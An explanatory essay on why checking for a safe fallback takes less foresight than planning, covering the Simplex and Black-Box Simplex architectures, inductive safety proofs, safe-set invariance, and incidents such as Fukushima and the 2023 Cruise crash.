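# Why checking for a safe fallback can be cheaper than planning good behavior

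## Safe states, fallbacks and planning horizons

A driver setting out across the country can't predict where queues will form or what the lorry in the next lane will do two hours later, but can tell at any moment whether there is room to stop. *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, in Britain's official Highway Code, includes the rule that drivers should choose a speed that lets them "stop well within the distance you can see to be clear". At 70 mph a typical car needs 96 metres to stop, 21 while the driver reacts and 75 while the car brakes, according to the table in The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026). A driver who always keeps that much clear road ahead will not run into a queue of stopped traffic, whatever happens on the rest of the trip.

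Engineers build the same arrangement into aircraft, robots and self-driving cars, and *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes extending it to chatbots and other AI systems. The arrangement relies on the claim that checking, before each action, that a known safe state is still within reach takes far less foresight than doing the task well. This seems obviously true for a car. How far it holds for other machines, and for software that acts on its own, depends on conditions that are easy to overlook with cars because cars already meet most of them.

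### Terms

The *state* of a system is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a driver, an autopilot or a program. A car's state includes its position and speed, the grip of its tyres and the movements of nearby vehicles. Two cars at the same spot, one travelling at 20 mph and the other at 70 mph, are in different states because the first can stop in 12 metres and the second needs 96.

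The *task policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions to do its job. In the car, it covers whatever gets the passengers to their destination, such as picking lanes and taking exits. Engineers often train such a policy from data, and it may be unverified. The *fallback policy*, which control engineers also call a backup policy or backup controller, is a fixed and usually simple rule for bringing the system into the *safe set*, such as braking firmly until the car stops. The safe set is a set of acceptable states in which the system can remain indefinitely, such as being parked off the road.

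A *recoverable state* is one from which the given fallback policy reaches the safe set without passing through an unacceptable state on the way. At 70 mph with 150 clear metres ahead, braking works and the state is recoverable. With 60 metres it isn't, even though the car has touched nothing yet. The word "given" matters. A skilled driver with 60 metres left might swerve round the obstacle, but if the fallback is braking in a straight line, the state doesn't count. (The larger set of states from which some course of action or other stays acceptable forever is the viability kernel, which is usually much harder to compute.)

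The *horizon* is how far ahead, in time or in steps, someone must predict consequences. By the Highway Code's figures, an emergency stop from 70 mph takes about five and a half seconds, so that is the horizon for braking. A *fallback check* tests, before an action is taken, whether it is acceptable and would leave the system in a recoverable state.

### Staying safe and getting the job done

People want a self-driving car to avoid unacceptable outcomes and to reach its destination. Bajcsy and Fisac treat the first demand, safety, as a constraint that must hold at every moment. They treat the second, doing the job, as an objective, such as total reward over time, which the agent can meet to varying degrees.

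Safety is easy to guarantee if the system doesn't have to do anything else. A car that never leaves the garage is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that their own mechanism could guarantee safety by rejecting every new command. It is harder to guarantee safety while leaving an ambitious task policy in charge most of the time. If that works, many of the task policy's mistakes do little harm, such as missing an exit and losing ten minutes.

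Crenshaw (2008) points out in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* that this style of design is useful only for jobs whose features divide into a minimal set and a desirable set.

### Three parts of foresight

"Foresight" can refer to at least three things, namely how far ahead one must look, how many alternatives one must compare, and how accurate the prediction must be. A check could require little of one and a lot of another. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* contains material on all three, because Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out to design both a safety check and a planner for Mobileye, a driving technology company.

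The paper's example of a planning problem is a car 200 metres before a motorway exit that it should take. A planner that looks only a second or two ahead cannot establish whether a small turn of the wheel leads to the exit lane. Checking for a fallback instead hardly shortens the horizon here, since at 70 mph the car covers 200 metres in about six and a half seconds and an emergency stop takes five and a half. The difference is larger for longer tasks. Whether to take the exit at all may depend on traffic an hour away, but the fallback check still only has to cover the five and a half seconds needed to stop.

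The number of alternatives makes a much bigger difference. If a planner chooses among ten sideways and ten forward accelerations, it has 100 possible actions at each step and $100^T$ sequences over $T$ steps. Mobileye's system made a decision every tenth of a second, so one second of driving allows $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, sequences. A fallback check covers only one, the proposed action followed by braking. Planners can avoid searching every sequence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cut the count to about 10,000 by replacing raw accelerations with manoeuvres, such as following one car or overtaking another, that each last perhaps ten seconds. It is fairer to compare the fallback check's one sequence with these 10,000 candidates, and the gap is still wide.

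Other road users complicate the count, because the check has to cover whatever they might do as well. For one car following another in a single lane, the worst case settles the matter: the front car brakes as hard as it might, and the rear car responds late. The smallest safe gap is then

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

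Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The plus sign turns a negative result into zero. For example, if both cars travel at 30 metres per second (67 mph), with a half-second response, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 6$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared, the gap is about 39 metres. Calculating this takes a few multiplications and no search, which is why *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of Mobileye's model, describes conditions of this kind as "instantly-checkable".

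A safety check can tolerate less accurate estimates than a planner can. A planner must rank options that are often nearly tied. On an empty road, starting a lane change now is barely better than starting it a tenth of a second later, so small errors in measurement or in a learned estimate can change the ranking. A check only has to determine whether the state is safe. Errors toward caution don't reduce safety, and an engineer can add a margin to push errors in that direction, but they do make the system less useful. If the check allows for a front car that could stop instantly, the gap in the example grows from 39 metres to 95, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that normal traffic could not flow on that assumption.

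Underestimating stopping distance is dangerous. The Highway Code's 21 metres of thinking distance at 70 mph corresponds to a reaction time of about two-thirds of a second. *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*, by the road safety charity Brake, cites research that puts the average thinking time at more than double the Code's. A driver that slow, on seeing a stopped lorry 96 metres away, covers more than 42 metres before braking and hits the lorry at 37 mph or more. The prediction behind a fallback check can therefore be crude, but it must not underestimate the worst case.

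### The Simplex architecture

The best-known early engineering form of the idea is the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) proposed making increasingly complex software reliable in critical roles by backing up a complex, untrusted controller with a simple, trusted one. He relied on simplicity because he questioned the common belief that diversity in how engineers construct software makes it robust.

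*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct and also have a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any item, and then check in linear time (one pass through the list) whether the output is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is correct either way, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

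Controlling a machine is harder, because often nobody can establish whether a command is the right one. Sha argues that it is enough to determine that the state after the command still lies within the stability margin, where the simple controller can keep the system under control. The system rejects any command that might lead outside the margin and accepts every other command, even a clumsy or pointless one. This takes less foresight because the system doesn't have to judge whether a command is good.

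Simplex has three parts. The *advanced controller* is the task policy, which performs well but has not been fully verified. The *baseline controller* is the fallback policy, which is usually worse at the job but simple enough for engineers to prove safe. The *decision module* uses the current state to check the advanced controller's proposed command, then sends the machine either that command or the baseline controller's. Control can also return to the advanced controller, which in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) happens once the system is safe and stable. Engineers now use the general term *safety filter* for a component that passes, changes or replaces a task policy's actions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides the decision module's work between a monitor, which tests the proposed action, and an intervention scheme, which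 overrides the action if it fails the test.

One of the prototypes balanced a rod on a cart that moved along a track. Its purpose was to let developers load untested control software while the machine was running. Crenshaw describes two ranges of rod angle and cart position. Outside the wider range, the rod falls. The untested software kept control only inside the narrower range, and the proven controller took over outside it. Sha finds the same pattern in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller written for it and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The newer controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's stability envelope.

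The narrower range is necessary because of inertia. The decision module cannot just predict the next state and reject the command if that state is unacceptable. Mehmood and colleagues explain that the next state of a physical system may be perfectly acceptable but leave too little time for corrective action. Crenshaw gives the example of a car 3 metres from a wall and moving toward it at 3 metres per second, which is safe now but not a second later. A car doing 70 mph moves about 3 metres in a tenth of a second, so a module that looks only that far ahead would first reject a command about 3 metres from the obstacle, though braking alone takes 75 metres.

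The decision module therefore has to test whether the next state is recoverable. It can simulate the fallback all the way to the safe set, or check the state against a set of recoverable states worked out beforehand. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to do the second. The method shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step, and switches to the baseline controller when the state lies outside the smaller set. For the car at 70 mph and ten checks a second, that means adding roughly 3 metres to the braking distance. Real equipment needs a larger margin because, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, sensing and switching also take time, much like a driver's reactions. If the test passes at every step, the car can always still stop, and by induction this holds for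 a drive of any length.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a softer use of the same quantity. Its filter monitors the stopping margin, which is the room that would be left if braking began now, and mixes some braking into the task policy's command when the margin falls below a threshold.

Simplex's safety does not depend on what is inside the advanced controller. One of Sha's examples of an unverifiable component is a patient recovering from surgery who presses a button for more morphine. The pump has to be safe even if the patient presses it too often. The baseline controller and the decision module, however, have to work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes either of the other two parts leaves the machine unprotected.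 The software also cannot protect against a danger that it cannot measure. Crenshaw concedes that a faulty sensor could still have brought the rod down in the pendulum prototype.

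## How a short check can give unlimited safety

The induction that lets a check of five and a half seconds cover a drive of any length works the same way for a car, a robot or an aircraft.

The agent starts with a working plan, one that brings it safely to the safe set and keeps it there. Whenever the task policy proposes an action, the system builds a new plan that begins with this action and continues with the fallback. If the new plan passes the check, it replaces the old one. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the agent keeps the old plan and carries out its next step. Either way, the agent still has a working plan after the step. The same is therefore true after every later step, although nobody had to predict those steps in advance.

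A single plan guarantees safety forever because it ends in the safe set. Replacing the plan repeatedly lets the agent keep working instead of following one plan to its end and stopping there.

Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, prove the point about single plans as a short lemma. Their program, gatekeeper, joins the beginning of a planned route to a backup manoeuvre. Suppose that the time is now $t_0$, that the switch to the backup comes at $t_s$, and that the manoeuvre takes $T_B$ seconds to reach the safe set. If $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$ and $S$ is the set of acceptable states, then

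$$x(t)\in S \ \text{ for } t_0\le t\le t_s+T_B \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x(t)\in S \ \text{ for all } t\ge t_0$$

At time $t_s+T_B$ the system is in the safe set. The backup controller keeps it there from then on, and every state in the safe set is acceptable, so the check can stop at $t_s+T_B$.

### The check at work in a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) towards an obstacle 80 metres ahead. It can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and its computer chooses a new command every tenth of a second. The stored plan is to brake immediately, which would stop the car in $30^2/(2\times 6)=75$ metres, 5 metres short of the obstacle.

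Suppose the task policy selects acceleration instead. The check uses the minimum-gap formula for two cars, with the front car standing still. The distance covered during the step plus the braking distance afterwards must not exceed the distance to the obstacle. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second, it covers 3.01 metres and then needs 76.0 metres to brake. The total of 79.01 metres is less than the 80 metres to the obstacle, so the acceleration is allowed. The stored plan is now to brake from 30.2 metres per second, with 76.99 metres left.

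A tenth of a second later, the task policy proposes accelerating again. A second such step, followed by braking, would need 80.04 metres, so the check rejects it. The car carries out its stored plan instead and stops about five seconds later, about 1 metre short of the obstacle.

Even holding its speed for another tenth of a second would have failed the check, because the car would then have needed 79.02 metres in total to stop. To keep control, the task policy would have had to propose braking at about 4.1 metres per second squared. If the obstacle is a lorry that drives off while the car is slowing down, the task policy's next proposal may pass the check, which would return control to it.

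The same argument works when obstacles move, though the calculations are longer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction to prove that a car which keeps their minimum gap, and responds properly when the gap gets too small, will not hit the car in front. They divide a drive into stretches that each begin with a safe gap. If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must brake, after its response time, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The minimum gap is large enough to prevent a collision in the meantime. A stopped car may not set off again until the gap is safe, so the next stretch also begins with a safe gap.

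They chose their rules to make this proof possible. Under other rules, an action that looks safe might lead to an accident much later, through what they call "butterfly effects", and anyone verifying the action would have to trace all of these. The usual alternative to a proof is test driving. They estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles to show that a self-driving car causes no more than one death in a billion hours. Changing one line of the planning software would mean starting again. An inductive proof that makes no assumptions about the task policy remains valid however that policy changes.

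### Black-Box Simplex

In the original Simplex architecture, engineers have to prove beforehand that the baseline controller is safe from every state in which it might take over. This is hard to do for many controllers that work well in practice, such as neural networks. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex does without the proof. It treats both controllers as black boxes, either of which may be wrong, and checks what they propose while the machine is running. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, restate the theory and extend it to groups of machines. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines under the control of software.)

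Time runs in steps. In state $x_i$, a command $u_i$ and a disturbance $w_i$, such as a gust of wind, produce the next state, $x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i,w_i)$. The paper calls a state admissible if it meets every physical limit and safety requirement.

A *permanently safe command sequence* is a finite list of commands that always keeps the machine in an acceptable state, whatever the disturbances, if the machine carries them out in order and then repeats the last one forever. For a car on a clear road, one example is fifty-odd braking steps followed by "stay put".

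A *recoverable command* is one that leads to a state from which some permanently safe sequence exists, whatever the disturbance. This definition is looser than that of a recoverable state because any such sequence counts, even one the baseline controller would never find.

At each step the advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline controller adds a continuation to form a candidate sequence. The decision module checks the candidate and either stores it in place of the sequence it already holds or discards it. The machine then carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the module deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

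Sheikhi and colleagues call a decision module correct if it accepts only permanently safe sequences. They prove that if a correct module starts with a permanently safe sequence, every state the system reaches will be acceptable, no matter what the two controllers propose.

To prove this, suppose the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state. If the module accepts the candidate, the new sequence is also permanently safe, because the module is correct. If it discards the candidate, it keeps the old sequence. The machine then carries out the first command. The rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the next state, because the definition already allowed for every disturbance that could have occurred during the step. Since the stored sequence was permanently safe at the start, it remains so after every step.

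To rely on the proof, one must trust the decision module, the model it uses for predictions, and the first sequence. Finding a first sequence is much easier than designing a controller that is safe from every state, because the sequence only has to work from one. In the paper's experiments, robots that start at rest can stay where they are, and aircraft can fly in clockwise circles forever.

Ordinary software faults do little damage. If a controller enters an infinite loop and proposes nothing, the decision module waits until a time limit and then continues the stored sequence. It does the same if its own calculation overruns. Sheikhi and colleagues warn that the architecture is a poor fit for a system where this happens too often, but the faults reduce performance rather than safety.

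Since a module that discarded every candidate would also count as correct, the paper adds a transparency theorem, with conditions under which the advanced controller stays in full control:

- Every command that the advanced controller proposes is recoverable.
- The baseline controller is optimal, which means that it finds a permanently safe sequence beginning with the proposed command whenever there is one.
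- The decision module is optimal, which means that it accepts every permanently safe sequence and no others.

The proof considers one step at a time. The advanced controller's proposed command is recoverable, so a permanently safe sequence begins with it. An optimal baseline controller will find such a sequence, though not necessarily the same one. An optimal decision module will accept that sequence, and the machine will carry out its first command, which is the one the advanced controller proposed.

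These conditions are much stricter than those for safety, and few real systems will meet them exactly. The theorem is still useful for diagnosis. If the advanced controller loses control even though its command was recoverable, either the baseline controller missed an existing plan or the decision module failed to confirm a good one.

A simple fallback often causes overrides of this kind. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that such filters judge an action by whether the backup would work after it, even where carrying on with the task would be perfectly safe. For example, if the fallback is to brake at once, a car approaching a level crossing fails the check when braking would leave it standing on the tracks, even if it could safely drive straight across. Gatekeeper can avoid this problem by trying later moments for the switch to the fallback, so that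 "cross, then brake" passes, but its prediction then has to cover the whole crossing.

### Four conditions

Both theorems are about a mathematical model, so the safety guarantee carries over to a real machine only if four conditions hold.

1. A safe set exists. Without one, the plan has nowhere to end. A car can park, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its safe set has to consist of ways of flying.
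2. The fallback reaches the safe set. It has to do this from wherever the next action leaves the system, with the brakes, fuel and time that remain.
3. The prediction covers what can really happen. "Whatever the disturbance" in the theorem means whatever disturbance the model includes.
4. The check and the switch always work. The decision module must never accept a bad plan, and the machine must actually change over to the stored one when it should.

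The braking car shows how little it may take to break them. When the check rejected the second acceleration, the car had 76.99 metres to stop in and needed 76.00. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 5 metres per second squared instead of 6, it hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second (27 mph). If the brakes work fully but the switch to braking comes half a second late, while the car holds its speed, it hits the obstacle at about 13 metres per second.

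Other road users' behavior is harder to predict than a car's braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than the model allows. They also note that a car surrounded by others cannot stop one of them from driving into it. They therefore guarantee only that the car will never cause an accident. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* adopts a similar standard for a safety layer that fits around existing route planners. Its guarantee covers anything other road users do within the traffic rules, but not someone running a red light.

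Other agents are easier to predict if they run the same check. In *R3R* (2025), a method for groups of robots, each robot always follows a committed trajectory that is safe for all future time. Before a robot changes its trajectory, it must certify that the new one is safe given the trajectories the others have committed to. The robots then don't have to guess what their neighbours will do, as long as each one keeps to its trajectory.

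Computers can check the logic of such arguments. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, from NASA's collection of technical reports, formalises Simplex in PVS, a system for writing and checking proofs. Engineers who fit a system into the framework get the framework's safety properties by construction, even if a component is a neural network. But they still have to measure whether the brakes can achieve a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared.

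Separating an untrusted source of proposals from an independent evaluator is also not enough to provide the guarantee. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for the advice that language models give in industry, borrows this separation and cites Black-Box Simplex as a precedent. It doesn't have the formal guarantee, because it is an evaluation tool and doesn't control a plant in real time.

### Robots and F-16s

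Sheikhi and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on two simulated systems in which both controllers could go wrong. In one, robots start at rest around a circle with a radius of 10 units and have to reach the opposite side without any two coming closer than 1.7 units. Both controllers plan ten steps (three seconds) ahead by numerical optimisation. The researchers made the controllers unsafe by stopping the optimisation early.

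In a run with seven robots, the baseline controller's plan at step 11 would have made two of them cross paths. The decision module rejected it, and the plan from the previous step kept all seven apart. In a harder run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten plans. All 12 robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The end of a plan needs as much care as the rest of it. In the robot experiment, the last command is always zero acceleration, so the robots then coast in straight lines. The decision module accepts a plan if the robots keep their distance throughout and if, at the end, the straight paths ahead of them don't cross. This check is not quite enough, because a fast robot can pass just behind a nearly stationary one, much closer than the 1.7 units, without the paths ahead of them crossing.

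The aircraft experiment uses a better test, which requires that by the end of the plan the aircraft are flying nearly level and the distance between every pair has been growing for several seconds. When two bodies move in straight lines at constant speed, the distance between them never shrinks once it starts growing. So if the aircraft hold their course and speed after the plan ends, a few seconds of simulation are enough to establish that they will never get closer again.

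The aircraft are F-16s, each with 16 state variables. They start around a circle and fly towards the far side at 807 feet per second, so without intervention they would all meet in the middle. The baseline controller consists of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. There was good reason to distrust it, because it was designed for two aircraft and the networks imperfectly compress tables that took up hundreds of gigabytes.

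Sheikhi and colleagues compared the networks alone with the same networks inside Black-Box Simplex. A separation of less than 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Separation that the check enforced | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,500 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,500 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 7 | 277 ft | 1,500, 1,000 or 500 ft | above the limit each time |
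| 15 | collision | 1,500 ft | 1,500.5 ft |

The case with 15 aircraft has 240 state variables. The aircraft completed it by flying something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but sent the aircraft on much wider detours than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their direct routes.

Half a foot of spare distance is very little for an aircraft, but it was enough here because the check could use the same equations that moved the simulated aircraft, so its predictions were right. A real system would have to allow for errors in the sensors and the model. The researchers allowed for such errors in tests with the seven robots by calculating every position the robots might reach, instead of one predicted path. On a laptop, this took about 1.5 milliseconds with uncertain sensors and 2 milliseconds with a disturbance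 at every step, well within the 300 milliseconds between the robots' commands.

The aircraft example has less computing time to spare. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and each aircraft needs a new command every two seconds. In that time, a single processor simulating 15 aircraft one after another would cover only about seven seconds of flight for each. The aircraft need almost a minute just to reach the middle of the circle, so a working version would probably have to simulate them in parallel.

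### Safe without getting anywhere

Neither theorem guarantees that the agent finishes its job, because even full transparency only leaves the advanced controller in charge, and that controller may be bad at the job.

The robots could stay safe without reaching their targets. In repeated trials of 200 steps each, 42% of the robots reached their targets when there were 11, and 8% did when there were 12. With 13 or more, none did. The run in which all 12 arrived therefore looks lucky. Whenever the decision module rejected a proposal, every robot went back to the stored plan, which drove them out of the circle. The module would then accept the advanced controller's commands for a few steps, and the robots would head inward again until the next rejection sent them back out. Sheikhi and colleagues compare this to a livelock, in which a program keeps running but makes no progress. With 13 robots,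 the robots finished an average of 31.8 units from their targets, although the circle in the earlier runs was only 20 units across.

The proposed remedy is to send robots back to the stored plan one at a time, repeating the check after each, until the mixture of old and new commands passes. In the worst case, every robot goes back to the stored plan, so the safety theorem still applies. With this change, 94% of the robots arrived when there were 13 of them, and 59% when there were 16. It requires up to one extra check for each robot.

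### Harm that leaves the fallback intact

The theorem guarantees acceptable states, but people decide what counts as acceptable. If they require only enough room to stop, a getaway driver who always leaves that much room passes every check. So does a car that keeps its distance while driving through a street closed for a children's party. To rule out the second case, someone has to include the closure in the definition.

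In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) measured this in a driving simulator. They gave a car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted zone, in 108 runs for each safety method. With no safety filter, the car completed its mission at a rate of 0.44 and violated restricted zones at a rate of 0.31. Adding a Simplex filter that checked for collisions and similar dangers changed neither rate, even though the filter switched to the fallback an average of 1.4 times per run. Entering a restricted zone doesn't bring a car closer to a crash or weaken its brakes, so it doesn't trigger the filter.

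Tsai and Hariri widened the definition by building a monitor that also predicts whether the car will miss checkpoints, enter restricted zones or run out of fuel. Mission success rose to 0.73, and the rate of zone violations fell to 0.15.

That is a real improvement, though it is far from a guarantee. The monitor simulates the proposed command for several steps and rejects it if the result looks bad, but it doesn't test whether the fallback would succeed from the resulting state. In all 30 runs that still failed, the fallback had taken over and did not prevent the failure. In 24 of them, the car also broke the ordinary limits for safe driving.

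When engineers add a harm to the definition, they also have to re-examine the safe set and the fallback. If being inside a restricted zone is unacceptable, for example, the car has to start braking or turning before it reaches the boundary. Braking after it enters would leave it parked inside the zone.

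## What makes a state safe to fall back to

A backup plan has to end in a state where the system can safely stay, so the first of the four conditions is that a safe set of states exists. Mehmood and colleagues observe that if people consider it safe for a system to land or stop, staying there forever is safe too. That seems to cover many machines, but some systems cannot stop at all, and a car stopped on a motorway is less safe than one in a garage.

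### Invariance

The property that a safe set needs is invariance. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, define it for a system without disturbances: a set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it remains inside it at all later times. Real machines also have to cope with wind, ice and other people. Let $S_b$ be the safe set, $k_b(x)$ the fallback policy's command in state $x$, and $W$ the set of disturbances that the engineers consider. With $f$ giving the next state as before, $S_b$ is invariant if

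$$f(x,\,k_b(x),\,w)\in S_b \quad\text{for every } x\in S_b \text{ and every } w\in W$$

The formula covers only one step, but by the same induction as before, the system then stays in the set at every later step.

Gacsi and colleagues give three conditions that a safe set and its fallback must meet. Every state in the set must be acceptable, the fallback must never require more than the brakes or motors can deliver, and the fallback must keep the system in the set. They note that engineers have typically designed such pairs from physical intuition and have not always verified the last condition.

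It is easy to overlook a disturbance when judging whether a state is safe. An aircraft that holds a steady bank flies in a circle relative to the air around it. In a wind of 10 metres per second, that circle drifts over the ground by 600 metres a minute. Two aircraft circling side by side drift together and keep their distance, but an aircraft circling near a mountain can drift into it. Circling there is therefore safe indefinitely if $W$ contains only still air, but unsafe if $W$ contains a steady wind towards the mountain.

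### States that need support

A car doing 70 mph with 60 metres of clear road ahead is harmless now but cannot stop in time, while a car in a locked garage stays harmless even if left unattended for a month. Many states that people call safe are harmless only while something keeps working, such as a pump, an engine or somebody's attention. Such a state can belong to a safe set only if the engineers count the support as part of the state and include its likely failures in $W$.

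A car stopped in a live traffic lane depends on every driver who comes up behind it paying attention. That may be good enough on an empty street at night, but on a motorway a driver who reacts slowly can hit the stopped car at 37 mph.

The simulated F-16s could circle forever, but real ones could circle only until their fuel ran low. Fuel is part of a real aircraft's state and only decreases, so no set of circling states is invariant, and the fallback plan has to end on a runway. For an airliner over an ocean, the fallback check may therefore have to look hours ahead instead of five and a half seconds. On a short flight, it could have to look as far ahead as the flight plan itself.

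Nuclear reactors need cooling even after they shut down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat. This heat is about 6% of full power just after shutdown and about 1% an hour later. In each of the larger reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on 11 March 2011, 1% was about 24 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly 40 tonnes of water an hour.

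When the earthquake struck, the three running reactors shut down as designed. The earthquake also cut off outside power, so diesel generators took over. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the generators, and over the next few days all three cores melted. The owner had assessed the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and this one reached about 14. The safe set was "shut down and cooled", but the tsunami that ended the cooling was outside the $W$ that the engineers had planned for.

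A patient in the middle of an operation needs even more support. If the surgeon simply stops, the patient is left with an open wound and still depends on a ventilator and an anaesthetist. One fallback is damage-control surgery for badly injured patients, in which surgeons stop the bleeding, cover the wound temporarily and finish the repair a day or two later. This takes skill and isn't possible at every point in every operation. Once a surgeon has taken out a failing heart for a transplant, the patient is safe only after the new one is in and working. To check for a fallback at that point, the surgeon would have to predict whether the rest of the operation will succeed, which takes as much foresight as the operation itself.

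### Minimal risk condition

For driverless cars, the nearest official term to a safe set is *minimal risk condition*, from the engineering body SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016. It means, roughly, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3 of SAE's automation scale, a human driver must be ready to take over and bring the car to this state, while at level 4 the car must reach it on its own.

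Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the risk doesn't have to be minimal in any objective sense. He adds that safety is outside J3016's stated scope.

Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022), asked whether stopping in a live lane should count as a safe fallback. He distinguished the condition a car can reach from the one people should expect it to reach. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is all anyone should expect. But if the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a clear path to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, even though the rest of the car still works and the shoulder is still there. Smith would count this as a failure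 of the automated driving system.

The term "minimal risk condition" becomes circular without a minimum standard. If it means whatever stop the system can achieve, every system that can stop always achieves it, and level 4 can't be distinguished from level 3. Smith proposes requiring a stop outside the traffic lanes, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle makes that impossible.

Regulators have not settled what makes a fallback state safe. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UNECE's *ADS*, a draft amendment from the UN commission behind the forum, uses the more modest phrase "mitigated risk condition". SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the reporting rules, notes that they do not define an unsafe place or require a company to report a car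 that reaches this condition in one.

### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise. The driverless car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her some 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analyzed the crash in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Exponent traced the car's second movement to an error in how the software classified the collision. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was programmed to stop in the outermost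 lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software rejected the car's position as a place to stop.

The main fault was therefore in the prediction, which started from wrong information about the current situation. The safe set was good enough in this case, because the car had already stopped somewhere that met Cruise's requirement. Emergency crews asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was.

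The fallback was also flawed, because it allowed the car to move when the software could not determine what was underneath. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for the remote staff, who connected within five seconds but found it already pulling over. He suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the design. Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

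A much simpler check kept the injuries from being worse. As the trapped pedestrian resisted the car's motion, one wheel turned at a different speed from the others. The software treated this as a fault and stopped the car, which might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. It did this without establishing that a person was underneath.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and Fortune (2023) reported that the new software would keep a car stationary after a similar crash.

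### Waymo, December 2025

Standing still can also do harm. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the report, so many taxis requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delays added to the congestion.

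*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the scale of the stalls, partly using figures that Waymo disclosed. The 829 Waymo cars in the area had 1,593 stalls of more than two minutes, nearly two per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

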